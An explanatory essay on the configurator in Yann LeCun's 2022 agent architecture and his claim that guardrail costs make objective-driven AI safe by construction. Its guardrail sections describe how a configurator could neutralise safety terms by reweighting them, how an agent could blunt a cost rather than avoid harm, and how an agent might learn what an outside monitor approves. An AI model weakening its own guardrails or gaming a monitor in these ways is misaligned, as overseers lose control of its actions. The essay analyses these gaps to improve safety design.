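# The configurator in Yann LeCun's 2022 architecture for autonomous machine intelligence, and the case for safety by guardrail costs

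## The six modules and how the agent plans

Yann LeCun's architecture for autonomous machine intelligence is a design for an AI agent that simulates the consequences of possible actions and chooses the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed it in June 2022 in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. The agent has six modules. One of them, the configurator, sets up the others for each task, and LeCun considers it the least understood part of the design.

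From 2023 LeCun presented the same design as objective-driven AI, and argued that it can be safe by construction, meaning that its safety comes from its structure rather than from training it to behave well. His argument is that if the agent acts only to lower a cost, its designers can add fixed terms, called guardrail costs, that give unsafe outcomes a high cost whatever the task. How much safety these terms can provide depends on the details of the planning process and on what the configurator can change in it.

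The 2022 document is a position paper, with no working system and no experiments. LeCun writes that other authors had already formulated almost all of its ideas, claims priority for none of them, and offers a proposal for fitting them together. (Near the end the paper is a little less modest, and lists a few points that are perhaps original, starting with the overall architecture.)

The architecture addresses how slowly machines learn. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, while the self-driving systems of 2022 had gone through millions of simulated trials and, in LeCun's judgement, still fell far short of human reliability. LeCun suggests this is because people and many animals carry a model of how the world works. A person can predict from a general grasp of physics that a car will skid if it takes a turn too fast, and slow down the first time, while a system that learns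 by trial and error may need thousands of attempts to find this out. So LeCun wants machines to learn mostly by watching, and to test their actions on an internal model before taking them in the world, where mistakes are expensive and sometimes dangerous.

### The modules

The six modules divide the work as follows.

- The configurator is the executive. Given a task, it adjusts the perception module, the world model, the cost and the actor to suit it.
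- The perception module turns signals from sensors into an estimate of the current state of the world, and extracts the part of that state which matters for the task.
- The world model fills in facts about the present that the sensors miss. It also predicts future states, including those that would follow from a proposed sequence of actions.
- The cost module computes a single number for any state, real or predicted. LeCun calls this number the energy and compares it to discomfort; the agent acts to keep it low. One part of the module, the intrinsic cost, is hard-wired, and another part, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic cost.
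- The short-term memory holds past, current and predicted states together with their costs. The critic learns from these records.
- The actor proposes sequences of actions, searches for the one with the lowest predicted cost, and sends commands to the motors or whatever else the agent acts with.

Four months before the paper, Meta AI previewed the design in *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022). The preview's examples of intrinsic cost are damage to the agent and the violation of "hard-coded behavioral constraints", so an early form of the guardrail idea predates the paper.

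The world model is a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). It turns observations into abstract representations and predicts the representation of what comes next, rather than pixels, so it can leave out unpredictable details such as the movement of leaves in the wind.

LeCun assumes that all the modules are differentiable. Roughly, this means that one can calculate how a small change in a module's input would change its output. The gradient is the list of these rates of change, one for each input. Neural networks use gradients to learn. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates them by working backwards from the final output, layer by layer, to find how each earlier quantity affected it.

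The agent can also use backpropagation to improve its plans. It starts from the energy of a predicted state and works back through the cost module and the world model to the actions that led to that state. This gives it a direction in which to change each action and a measure of how much the change would matter. Without gradients, it would have to guess a variation, simulate it, and see whether the cost went down. The agent can't backpropagate through the real world, so without a world model it could only estimate the effect of its actions by trying slightly different ones for real, which LeCun describes as slow and potentially dangerous.

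### Planning: Mode-2

LeCun calls planning Mode-2, after "System 2", the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's name for slow and deliberate thought. One episode runs like this:

1. The perception module encodes the sensor input x as a representation of the current state, s[0] = Enc(x).
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, a[0], a[1], …, a[T].
3. The world model predicts the states that would follow, each from the one before: s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]).
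4. The cost module scores every predicted state, and the scores add up to a total, F = ΣC(s[t]).
5. The actor revises the actions so as to lower F. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the actor has settled on a low-cost sequence.
6. The actor carries out the first action of that sequence, or the first few.
7. The short-term memory stores the states and their costs, and the whole process starts again from a new observation.

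A toy example (not LeCun's) illustrates step 5. Suppose a cart stands at position 0 and each action shifts it by the size of the action, so Pred(s, a) = s + a. Let the cost of a state be its squared distance from position 3. The actor first proposes two actions of size 1. The world model predicts positions 1 and 2, and the total cost is (1 − 3)² + (2 − 3)² = 5. The gradient is −6 for the first action and −2 for the second. Both are negative, so enlarging either action would lower the cost, and the first has more effect because it shifts both later positions. Before the cart moves, the actor can adjust each action against its gradient by a tenth of the gradient's size. The actions then become 1.6 and 1.2, the predicted positions become 1.6 and 2.8, and the total cost falls to 2.

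Control engineers call this procedure model-predictive control, and LeCun traces it back to the 1950s. In the "receding horizon" variant used here, the agent plans many steps ahead, carries out only the start of the plan, then observes again and makes a new plan. Each new observation corrects errors in the earlier predictions.

According to LeCun, the design differs from the classical method because the agent learns both its world model and its cost function. In *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, a set of lecture notes on the proposal, Dawid and LeCun (2023) name only the learned world model as the key difference and describe the cost as known. The two accounts are compatible, since the cost has a hard-wired part and a learned part, but which part is meant matters to anyone who wants to rely on the cost for safety. Dawid and LeCun also contrast the design with reinforcement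 learning, in which an agent learns from rewards it receives after acting. In LeCun's design, the cost function is inside the agent, so the agent can work out the cost of an imagined state without acting.

A plan can usually lead to several different futures, but the seven steps assume only one. The full version of the design therefore gives the world model extra inputs, called latent variables, which represent what the agent cannot know. One of them might represent whether the driver in front will turn left or right. Each setting of the latent variables yields a different predicted future. With k possible values at every step, there are k^t futures after t steps, so two values and ten steps give 1,024. The agent has to sample some and drop the rest.

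The actor can then look for the plan with the lowest average cost. LeCun also mentions counting the spread of the costs along with the average, so that the actor prefers a steadier plan to one that usually goes well but occasionally goes very badly. Against an opponent, as in a game, the actor should search for the futures with the highest cost to it. LeCun does not settle on one of these rules. The choice matters a good deal for a guardrail, because a rare disaster may barely raise the average cost.

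### Acting without planning: Mode-1

Planning takes a lot of computation because the agent must run its world model over many time steps, and again each time it revises the plan. The agent also has only one world model, which the configurator sets up for one task at a time, so it can't plan two complex tasks at once.

The agent handles everything else in Mode-1, named after Kahneman's fast and automatic "System 1". Perception encodes the state as before, and a component of the actor called the policy maps it directly to an action, a[0] = A(s[0]). The policy can be sophisticated and may look things up in the short-term memory, but the agent consults neither the world model nor the cost before it acts. The cost module still computes and records the energy of the current state. The agent can also improve its world model by predicting the next state and comparing the prediction with what it then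 observes.

The agent can learn a good policy from its own planning. It first works in Mode-2 to find a low-cost sequence of actions, ǎ[0], …, ǎ[T]. Training then adjusts the policy to reduce D(ǎ[t], A(s[t])), which measures the gap between the planned action and the one the policy would choose in the same state. After enough training, the policy produces in a single pass something close to what planning would have found. LeCun speaks of skills "compiled" into the policy. Similarly, learner drivers think through every gear change until practice makes it automatic. One agent can have several policies, each for its own set of tasks, and run them at the same time. A policy can also supply a first draft of the action sequence, which Mode-2 then improves.

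In Mode-2, the agent simulates an action and calculates its cost before taking it. Mode-1 saves this work, but the costs can then influence an action only through the plans that the policy learned to imitate. The imitation is approximate, and it may be poor in states unlike those the agent planned for.

### The planning loop since 2022

LeCun warns that gradient search may fail when the cost jumps as the actions change, or when the agent must choose among separate options rather than adjust a quantity. He lists older search methods that the actor could use in those cases.

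Many planners since built on JEPA world models search by sampling. The planner in *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (2026) draws 300 candidate action sequences at random, runs them through the world model, keeps the 30 with the lowest cost, and draws the next 300 from a distribution fitted to those 30. Over 30 rounds, it simulates 9,000 sequences for one plan. The agent then carries out the whole plan, which takes 25 steps in the environment, before planning again. *VJEPA* (2026) describes a simpler procedure with a single round of sampling, after which the agent takes only the first action of the best sequence. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (2026) includes experiments with a planner that still uses gradients, much as LeCun described, taking 50 gradient steps each time the agent replans.

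LeCun's 2022 design adds up the cost of every state along the way, and *VJEPA* does the same. In *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* the cost is only the squared distance between the abstract representations of the last predicted state and the goal. The planners in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* also score only the end point. That is enough to test whether an agent reaches a goal, but it would not be enough for a guardrail, because a plan that did harm on the way and ended in the right place would score no worse than a harmless one.

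Sampling and gradient-based planning both depend on the world model being accurate. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) describes how even a small prediction error can build up over a simulated sequence until the planner ranks a poor plan above a better one. The paper compared a new world model with a standard one of equal size, using the same kind of planner on simulated walking and running tasks. The new model led to better results on two tasks, and the standard model did better on a third. A planner needs accurate predictions of harm as much as accurate predictions of success.

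LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs to build world models. Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) put the company's first funding round at $1.03 billion. On its website, AMI Labs describes agents that use world models to plan sequences of actions "subject to safety guardrails".

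## What the configurator does to each module

In LeCun's design, the configurator sets up the other modules so that the actor can search for a low-cost plan. The search requires a description of the scene that includes the right objects, a world model that can predict what will happen to them, and a cost that measures progress on the task. The configurator receives signals from every other module and changes their parameters, attention and internal connections. For instance, it can activate part of a network or send a signal down one path rather than another.

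### Extra tokens and routing

Much of the proposed mechanism relies on the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. A transformer works on a list of vectors called tokens, which may stand for words, patches of an image or objects in a scene. In each layer, token i receives a weighted sum of information from the tokens in the list, Σα[i,j]v[j], where v[j] is the information from token j and α[i,j] is its attention weight. The weights for token i add up to 1. The network calculates them from the tokens, so they differ from one input to the next.

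LeCun suggests that the configurator's output could be extra tokens in this list. In the first layer, an extra token takes a share of the attention and mixes its content into the other tokens. The altered tokens then produce different attention weights among themselves in the next layer, and so on up the network. The trained parameters stay the same, but the network computes a different function. Prompting a language model works in much the same way, since one network can translate or summarise a text depending on the instruction that comes first.

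As an alternative to extra tokens, LeCun expects the configurator to adjust a network's weights directly, or to control where signals go, when the processing is simple and fast.

### Perception, world model, actor and critic

An invented task helps to show what this means for each module. Suppose a robot has to fasten a bracket to a board with a screw and a nut. (LeCun mentions assembly with screws, but this example is only an illustration.)

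People can prime their perception to find an item in a cluttered drawer, spot fruit or prey in a forest, read, or count events. LeCun wants the configurator to prime the agent's perception module in the same way. If the task requires detecting simple patterns quickly, the configurator may adjust the early layers of a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters. If the task depends on how objects relate to each other, it may add tokens to the later, transformer layers. For the bracket, those tokens should make the state include the positions of the screw, holes and nut, and leave out the other tools on the workbench.

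Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *World Models with Configurable Perception*, built this part of the design. Their encoder feeds the image and a short written query about the target object into a transformer, and learns to represent the scene as it would look without distracting objects. The world model and the planner then work with that representation. The researchers tested the design on three simulated tasks, adding up to eight moving objects that looked like the target. With all eight present, the agent kept on average 83.8% of its success rate in clean scenes, while the comparison methods kept 42.0%.

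In another test, they changed only the query. The agent succeeded in 67.8% of trials with the right query and 31.6% with a query about another object in the scene, barely more than the 29.1% that random actions achieved. The query therefore configures perception, and a wrong one can ruin the plan even when every other part works. In these experiments, Shen and colleagues supplied the queries. The result also matters for guardrail costs, because a cost term can respond only to what the state contains. An encoder that keeps the screw and the nut and drops everything else might also drop a person's hand.

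The world model needs different settings for different time spans. Over a fraction of a second, predicting a scene mostly means moving small image features to slightly different positions, and LeCun proposes that the configurator control the circuits that route them. Over longer spans, prediction depends on how objects affect each other, and LeCun prefers a transformer configured with tokens. A transformer gives the same result for each object regardless of the order in which the objects are listed, so designers do not have to reserve one slot for the screw and another for the nut. The assembly robot would need routing to predict how the screw shifts in the camera image as the gripper moves, and tokens to predict whether the bracket will stay up once the nut is on.

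In one variant of the design, the configurator also sets the probabilities of the latent variables. This gives it some control over which futures the agent simulates. If it assigned a very low probability to a screw slipping, the planner would rarely consider that outcome.

LeCun says less about the actor. The configurator adjusts the actor's policy to the task, so that Mode-1 produces suitable actions without planning. For example, the robot might have a general skill for turning a screwdriver, which the configurator would adapt to the size of this screw. In Mode-2, the configurator affects the actor mostly through the cost.

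The configurator sets subgoals through the critic, whose output is a weighted sum of several trainable parts, TC(s) = Σv[j]TC[j](s). By changing the weights v[j], the configurator can direct the agent towards one subgoal after another. It can also weight the terms of the intrinsic cost, which is a more delicate matter for safety. LeCun also imagines a more flexible critic, a transformer that learns to measure how far a state is from meeting a condition such as "is the nut set on the screw?" Extra tokens would specify which condition to measure.

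When the configurator moves to a new subgoal, it must also keep weight on any earlier subgoals that must still hold. In the bracket example, let TC[1] be 0 when the screw is in its hole and 1 when it is not, and let TC[2] do the same for the nut on the screw. The configurator starts with weights of 1 and 0, and the robot inserts the screw. If the configurator then switches to 0 and 1, a plan that knocks the screw out while threading the nut onto it ends with a cost of 0, the same as a plan that leaves the screw in place. With weights of 1 and 1, the first plan has a cost of 1 and the second still has a cost of 0.

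### Why the agent has one configurable world model

An agent could avoid most of this by having a separate world model for every skill. LeCun gives two reasons for sharing one model instead. The agent can use the same circuits for many tasks, which saves memory if it can do the tasks one after another, and it can share knowledge between tasks. What a robot learns about screws while putting up a shelf should also help it open a battery compartment. LeCun supposes that a general model of an environment could serve many tasks if the configurator changed a small portion of its parameters each time, and that it would need less data than separate models. A shared model might also allow reasoning by analogy, with the agent applying the settings for one situation to another. But the agent then has to plan one task at a time.

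LeCun compares the configurator to structures in the prefrontal cortex that exercise executive control and direct attention. He also offers the "highly-speculative idea" that the illusion of consciousness may be a side effect of having a module like the configurator, and might disappear in a brain large enough to hold many independent world models.

### The missing account of subgoals

LeCun says that setting subgoals is perhaps the configurator's most important function. To attach the bracket, the robot must find the screw, push it through both holes, thread the nut and tighten it. Each stage needs its own cost, and the configurator has to switch from one to the next at the right moment. LeCun describes how the configurator could express these subgoals through the critic, but leaves open how it might learn to split a complex task into manageable parts. He calls the configurator "the most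 mysterious" of the design's poorly understood aspects. Meta AI's preview had already listed building and training the configurator among the unsolved problems.

Part of the difficulty is that the configurator has no obvious examples to learn from. The world model can learn from observed states, the critic from recorded costs, and the policy from finished plans, but the configurator has no comparable record of what a good set of subgoals would have been. Because all the modules are differentiable, the final cost could in principle be used to train the configurator too, but LeCun does not work out how.

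Another part of the paper seems to offer a way round the problem. There LeCun describes a hierarchical planner, which uses world models at two or more levels of detail. With two levels, it works like this:

1. A second encoder turns the detailed state s[0] into a more abstract one, s2[0] = Enc2(s[0]).
2. The high-level actor searches for abstract actions, a2[2] and a2[4], that lead to a final abstract state with a low cost, C(s2[4]). This cost defines the whole task.
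3. The abstract actions become conditions for the lower level. Two cost modules, C(s[2]) and C(s[4]), measure how far the detailed states at steps 2 and 4 are from satisfying them.
4. The low-level actor searches for real actions, a[0] to a[3], that make those two costs low.

The high-level "actions" are therefore subgoals. In LeCun's example, a commute to work breaks down into driving to the station and catching a train. Driving to the station includes leaving the house, which includes standing up and walking to the door, and so on down to the control of individual muscles. The agent can fill in the lowest levels only when it sees the actual obstacles and traffic lights.

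LeCun describes the procedure as top-down and greedy because the upper level fixes its plan before the lower level tries to carry it out. That plan might require the robot to reach a point that its arm cannot reach, so LeCun suggests optimising both levels together.

In this planner, a search produces the subgoals, so no separate module has to invent them. If the high-level world model can predict that a bracket will hold once a screw and a nut are in place, the search may find those stages. But the search still needs a cost for the whole task, a way to measure each condition at the level below, and an encoder that keeps the relevant objects. LeCun says only that the configurator may set up the cost modules for the current situation, and does not explain how this fits with the configurator's role of identifying the subgoals. A natural division would be for the configurator to translate the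 task into a top-level cost and prepare the modules, while the planner finds the intermediate steps.

### Who sets the subgoals in later systems

Meta's *V-JEPA 2* (2025) used a JEPA world model to control real robot arms. Meta first trained an encoder on video, then a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. The robot receives each task as an image of the desired result. The cost is the distance between the predicted outcome and that image, and the robot replans after every action. Meta tested the model on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data.

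For the hardest task in *V-JEPA 2*, picking up an object and placing it elsewhere, people also did the configurator's most important job, setting the subgoals. They gave the planner one image each of the gripper holding the object, the object near its destination, and the final result. They also fixed how long the planner worked towards each image, with 4 steps for the first, 10 for the second and 4 for the third.

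| Task in *V-JEPA 2* | Images supplied | Success with a cup | Success with a box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp the object | Final goal | 65% | 25% |
| Move while holding it | Final goal | 75% | 75% |
| Pick it up and place it | Final goal and two subgoals | 80% | 65% |

Each figure is an average over 20 trials, ten in each laboratory. The samples are small, and the robot did surprisingly better at picking up and placing the cup than at just grasping it. The developers acknowledge that pick-and-place without subgoal images would require their system to plan further ahead than it could.

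*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) tackles this by adding a second, higher-level planner. A learned encoder compresses stretches of robot movement into short codes, and a high-level world model predicts the state that each code leads to. Given one image of the final goal, the high-level planner searches for a sequence of codes that should reach it. The state predicted for the first code becomes the subgoal for a low-level planner of the kind used in V-JEPA 2. Both planners replan after every step, so the system needs no fixed schedule for changing subgoals.

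Given only the final image, the single-level planner failed in all its pick-and-place trials, while the two-level planner succeeded in 70% of 50 trials with a cup and 60% of 50 trials with a box. These rates are close to the 80% and 65% that V-JEPA 2 achieved with subgoals from people, although the experiments and training data differed. The single-level planner fails because it only tries to get closer to the goal image, so it won't make moves that at first increase the distance, such as reaching away from the destination to get the cup. The two-level planner's failures were mostly errors in judging depth or near misses, and *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* suggests that its coarse subgoals may lack the detail needed for precise movements.

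*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-authored, comes closer to the 2022 design. Each level of the model learns its own representation, so the higher levels can discard detail. When the agent steered a four-legged robot through a simulated maze, the higher levels retained the robot's position but lost much of the pose of its legs. Using three levels raised the success rate from 18% to 73%, but adding a fourth lowered it to 63%.

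Zhang and colleagues tested what the abstract representations contributed without subgoals. They let the lowest level plan alone but measured its distance to the goal in a higher level's representation. The three-level model then succeeded at most 22% of the time, so most of the improvement depended on planning at several levels. The difference was much smaller for the two-level model, 31% against 39%.

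Because higher levels discard detail, a guardrail cost at a higher level cannot detect a harm that depends on something only the lowest level represents. The high-level planner may then choose subgoals that lead to that harm.

People still define the task in these systems. Zhang and colleagues supply the goal as an observation, and each level of their model takes steps twice as long as those of the level below, whatever the task. For future work, they suggest goals stated in ordinary language and segments of variable length. Their tests on real-robot data compared plans with recorded human-guided movements, and no robot carried out the plans.

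The subgoals are also less flexible than the ones LeCun wants the configurator to set. The two-level planner in *Mind the Gap* (2026) uses encoded observations from points along a trajectory as its waypoints. Each waypoint describes a whole scene, whereas a subgoal such as "the nut is on the screw" specifies one relationship and leaves the rest of the scene free. These planners score a plan by its distance from a goal or subgoal, so they have no competing cost terms for a configurator to balance.

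*Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) proposes another kind of executive module, called System M. The paper cites the 2022 configurator as an earlier way to specify tasks flexibly, but focuses on learning. A child switches between watching others, trying things out and imitating, whereas engineers fix the stages of an AI system's training in advance. In the paper's architecture, System A learns from observation and System B learns from action. System M connects them to each other and to a memory of past episodes, and opens or closes the paths along which data flow.

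System M monitors summary signals, such as prediction error, uncertainty and the body's energy level, rather than processing images or motor commands. It uses these signals to choose what the other systems should do. The brain does something similar in sleep, when it shuts out most sensory input and movement but continues to replay memories. System M would also choose between habit and planning, which correspond roughly to Mode-1 and Mode-2.

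Dupoux and colleagues propose to hard-wire the core of System M as a table that determines when to explore, plan and act. An outer process modelled on evolution would shape the table, and the agent would not change it during its lifetime. They concede that this may seem extreme, because people pick up new learning strategies at school, but argue that a fixed controller can still support such learning. They present the whole architecture as a blueprint. It addresses how an agent could manage its own learning, but adds little to the 2022 paper's account of how to split a task into subgoals.

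*TFGN* (2026) presents a method for the continued training of large language models and calls it the first realisation of this framework at that scale. The method's controller regulates updates to the model during training, which is quite different from setting up an agent for a new task. A search of work published up to early December 2026 found no system with a learned configurator that sets up perception, world model, cost and actor for each task.

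## Guardrail costs and the argument for safety by construction

The guardrail costs are part of the same cost module that the configurator adjusts for each task, so the safety argument depends on which parts of the cost the configurator can change, and by how much.

### The cost formulas

LeCun defines the energy of a state s as the intrinsic cost plus the output of the critic, which he also calls the trainable cost:

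C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC(s) = Σu[i]IC[i](s)

TC(s) = Σv[j]TC[j](s)

Each IC[i] is a hard-wired term and each TC[j] is a trainable one. The configurator sets the weights u[i] as well as v[j].

The intrinsic cost terms give the agent its basic character. For a robot, LeCun suggests costs for excessive force on its body, for dangerous heat or chemicals, and for a low battery. Other terms could encourage it to stand up, explore or seek human company, and could make people's pain unpleasant to it. The cost should also be high when the agent wields a dangerous tool. LeCun prefers this method to programming each behaviour by hand because designers only have to define what is costly, and the agent can work out how to avoid it in conditions they didn't foresee.

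LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable, meaning that neither learning nor outside modification can change it. Otherwise, he warns, the agent could suffer a "behavioral collapse" or drift towards bad behaviour. He doesn't describe the mechanism, but if training could adjust the terms that produce the cost, it might lower the cost by making those terms less sensitive. For example, a robot might stop registering heat instead of keeping away from fire.

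LeCun would let the configurator control the critic in elaborate ways, but in the intrinsic cost he would let it change only the weights. More complex changes could make the agent's basic drives hard to control, "including cost terms that implement safety guardrails". This is a sensible precaution, but it leaves a gap because the terms are immutable but their weights are not. If the configurator sets a guardrail's weight to 0, the guardrail still computes the same number, but that number no longer affects the plan.

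The weights can also distort what the critic learns. The critic uses records in memory to learn to predict the intrinsic cost some time δ later, for example by reducing (IC(s[τ+δ]) − TC(s[τ]))². This prediction matters for safety because the planner simulates a limited number of steps, and only the critic can account for any harm after that. The stored cost is the weighted sum, so if the configurator gave a guardrail a low weight during past episodes, the records would understate the harm and the critic would learn to underestimate it. LeCun doesn't discuss this problem, though it follows from his formulas.

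### Prices and prohibitions

Suppose a delivery robot has two plans. Plan A goes through a crowded corridor and has a task cost of 1 and a guardrail cost of 4. Plan B takes a longer route and has a task cost of 6 and a guardrail cost of 0. If the task cost has a weight of 1 and the guardrail cost has a weight of u, the total cost is 1 + 4u for plan A and 6 for plan B.

| Rule | Plan A | Plan B | Agent's choice |
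|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail weight 1 | 5 | 6 | A |
| Guardrail weight 1.25 | 6 | 6 | Tie |
| Guardrail weight 2 | 9 | 6 | B |
| Hard limit: no guardrail cost allowed | Excluded | 6 | B |

The agent chooses plan B once the guardrail weight exceeds 1.25. With the hard limit, it always chooses plan B, however slow that route is. A weighted term therefore lets the agent violate the guardrail when the task gains enough from it, whereas a hard limit rules out the violation entirely.

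The configurator can change this choice without changing the guardrail weight, because it also sets the weight of the task cost. Suppose designers fix the guardrail weight at 2, so that the robot takes the long way round. If the configurator then doubles the task weight to 2, plan A costs 2 + 8 = 10 and plan B costs 12, so the robot goes back to the crowded corridor. The choice depends only on the ratio of the guardrail weight to the task weight, which must stay above 1.25 for the robot to take the long way round.

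The formulas suggest some remedies. These are inferences and not part of LeCun's proposal.

- **Fixed weights.** Designers could put the guardrail weights beyond the configurator's reach. As the example shows, they would also have to cap the weighted task cost. If the task cost of a whole plan can never exceed M, and any violation costs at least m, a guardrail weight above M/m makes every safe plan cheaper than every violation.
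- **A minimum weight.** The configurator could raise a guardrail's weight for risky work, such as carrying a knife, but never lower it below a floor. This is more flexible and needs the same cap.
- **Hard limits.** The planner could discard every plan whose predicted guardrail cost exceeds a limit, then choose the plan with the lowest task cost from the rest. The weights would then have no influence on whether the agent respects the guardrail.

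Hard limits also have problems. Sometimes no plan will satisfy them, and the agent will need a safe fallback. Stopping may be fine for a robot arm but not for a car on a motorway. Almost any plan could lead to harm in some unlikely future, so a strict ban on any risk of harm would rule out nearly everything. Designers would have to decide what probability of harm is acceptable.

In a 2022 forum post, *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, Ivan Vendrov calls the configurator "especially critical from an alignment perspective" because it modulates the cost. In Vendrov's reading, it is also the only way people can change the agent's motivations. Vendrov points out that LeCun does not specify what the guardrail terms are or how the configurator would learn to adjust them.

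If guardrail costs were completely immutable, people could not correct one that turned out to be badly designed. A workable version would probably have to let engineers change guardrail costs but prevent the agent from doing so, which is a looser requirement than the one LeCun described in 2022.

Vendrov also sees an advantage in the agent's explicit planning. People could inspect a plan for catastrophic states before the agent carries it out, if they can interpret the world model's representations. But this depends on each module performing only its own function. Vendrov warns that if engineers train the modules together, the configurator or the world model might learn policies of its own, which would make the plan a less reliable guide to what the agent will do.

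### How LeCun presents the guardrails

LeCun mentioned guardrails only in passing in the 2022 paper, but they became central to his talks. *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2023), the slides for a talk at MIT in July 2023, separates a task objective, which measures the distance to the goal, from a guardrail objective, which consists of "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". The agent looks for a sequence of actions that minimises both.

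In the same slides, LeCun applied the guardrail costs to every predicted state and the task cost to the final one, so harm done along the way would count against a plan. He also put guardrails at every level of the hierarchical planner, and noted that the agent could plan for the worst case or the average case.

The slides are less clear about the weights. They describe the intrinsic cost as immutable and only the trainable cost as "configurable", which might mean that LeCun no longer wanted the configurator to adjust the intrinsic weights, but he didn't explicitly withdraw the 2022 formulas. He also wrote that guardrail modules "implement constraints", which sounds like a prohibition. However, the agent still works by minimising objectives, so a guardrail may only be a penalty that other objectives can outweigh.

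LeCun also applied the idea to chatbots. The system first plans an abstract representation of its answer by minimising a task cost together with guardrail costs for matters such as factuality and toxicity. A language model then turns the representation into words. According to LeCun, minimising the costs "gives guarantees", and the system doesn't need fine-tuning based on human ratings of its answers. However, the guarantee can cover only the planned representation. The language model could still introduce an error or an insult when it writes the text, so the designers would also need to check the output.

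LeCun strengthened the claim over the following months. At MIT, he concluded that guardrail objectives can make such systems safe. In the Harvard version of *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) changed this to "safe by construction". He had already used the slogan "By design, not by fine-tuning" in slides for a January 2024 lecture at the University of Washington, also titled *Objective-Driven AI*.

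The alignment problem is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. In both the MIT and the Harvard slides, LeCun proposed to solve it by trial and error, with tests in isolated computer environments called sandboxes. He added that people already know how to design objectives for human and superhuman entities, because they make laws.

The comparison with law gives his position some support, since societies get useful results from imperfect rules. But legislators expect people to find loopholes, and they rely on courts and later amendments to deal with them. If guardrails are like laws, designers will get some of them wrong at first. "Safe by construction" would then describe the result of a long period of testing, not something the architecture provides from the start.

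LeCun's comparison with aviation also suggests that a system designed to be safe still needs testing. According to *Steering the future of AI*, Digital Watch's report on one of his talks, LeCun thinks built-in guardrails can reduce the risk to the level of air travel through careful engineering and regulation. Engineers design aircraft to be safe, but they also test them at length and investigate accidents. Vendrov expected LeCun's architecture to need similar work. The post compares this work to making self-driving cars safe, where engineers can understand each component but still have to test how the components interact.

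### Submission and empathy

LeCun gave his most concrete account of the guardrails in August 2025, in reply to Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton had argued at a conference in Las Vegas that people can't keep a more intelligent machine permanently subservient, and should instead try to give it something like a mother's instinct to care for her child.

LeCun replied on LinkedIn that this was a simplified version of his own proposal. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital* quotes the post, in which he proposed to "hardwire the architecture" so that a system can act only to complete the objectives people give it, subject to guardrails. The two main guardrails would be empathy and submission to humans. He compared them to the instincts and drives that evolution has built into animals.

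LeCun also wanted many simpler guardrails. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* gives two of his examples: "Don't run people over", and a rule against swinging an arm when people are nearby, especially while holding a kitchen knife.

The simple rules are much easier to turn into costs than empathy or submission. A robot could predict the positions of its arm and the people around it, and a guardrail cost could rise as the distance between them falls. Empathy would require the robot to represent what people feel, and submission would require it to recognise what they want and whose instructions it should follow.

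These guardrails can also conflict. If someone orders a robot to hurt another person, obeying would lower the submission cost but raise the empathy cost. Making these terms immutable doesn't resolve the conflict, because the outcome depends on their relative weights or on a rule that gives one priority. LeCun's examples don't include such a rule.

### The dispute with Bengio

Yoshua Bengio, the third winner of that Turing Award, doubts that AI systems should have goals at all. His *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that tries to understand the world without pursuing goals in it. Such a system could monitor AI agents and act as a guardrail for them. Bengio founded LawZero in June 2025 to build it, and Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026) puts the organisation's philanthropic funding at $40 million.

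LeCun responded to Bengio in February 2026, after Bengio spoke at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi. The blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* quotes his response at length. By LeCun's account, Bengio had said that goals could give AI systems dangerous drives, and that the systems should make predictions as an idealised scientist would. LeCun rejected the premise because he thinks no system can do anything useful without an objective. He wants systems that can do nothing except fulfil the goals people give them, and that "must" respect the guardrails by construction.

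The two proposals have more in common than this exchange suggests. LeCun's world model is also a predictor without goals, and a guardrail cost relies on its predictions to detect harm. Bengio's monitor would predict harm too, but from outside the agent. LeCun puts the prediction inside a planner that searches for low-cost actions. This search can find safe plans, but it may also find plans that look safe only because the prediction is wrong. An outside monitor doesn't entirely avoid that problem, since an agent might learn which actions the monitor approves, but it provides a check that the planner isn't directly optimising against.

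LeCun and Bengio agree that language models are unsafe. In the February statement, LeCun says this is because the models have no objectives and merely imitate the people who wrote their training text.

### The contrast with language models

LeCun's safety argument is partly a comparison with language models, which generate text one token at a time. In his MIT slides, he called them uncontrollable and supported this with a calculation. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of n tokens has a probability (1 − e)^n of being correct. When e is 0.001, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct only about 37% of the time, and longer answers are even less likely to be correct.

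The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never recover from one. Recent agents make the second assumption hard to maintain. The evaluation organisation METR found that public models can complete, half the time, tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, November 2026). If such a task took a million tokens, an illustrative figure, LeCun's formula would require an error rate below one in a million per token. It seems more likely that the agents make mistakes and correct many of them.

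In 2022, LeCun also wrote that giving language models a goal while they run is "essentially impossible". People now do this routinely by writing the goal in a prompt. LeCun still doubts the technology's prospects, and said at Davos in January 2026 that language models will never reach humanlike intelligence (Fortune, 2026). At the RAISE summit in July, he explained why he considers them a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

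The success of these agents does more to answer LeCun's doubts about their abilities than those about their safety. A prompt can include a safety rule, but whether the model follows it depends on what the model learned in training. In his design, a guardrail would be a separate component that applies to every new plan the agent considers. Engineers could test it on its own and see what cost it assigns to a plan.

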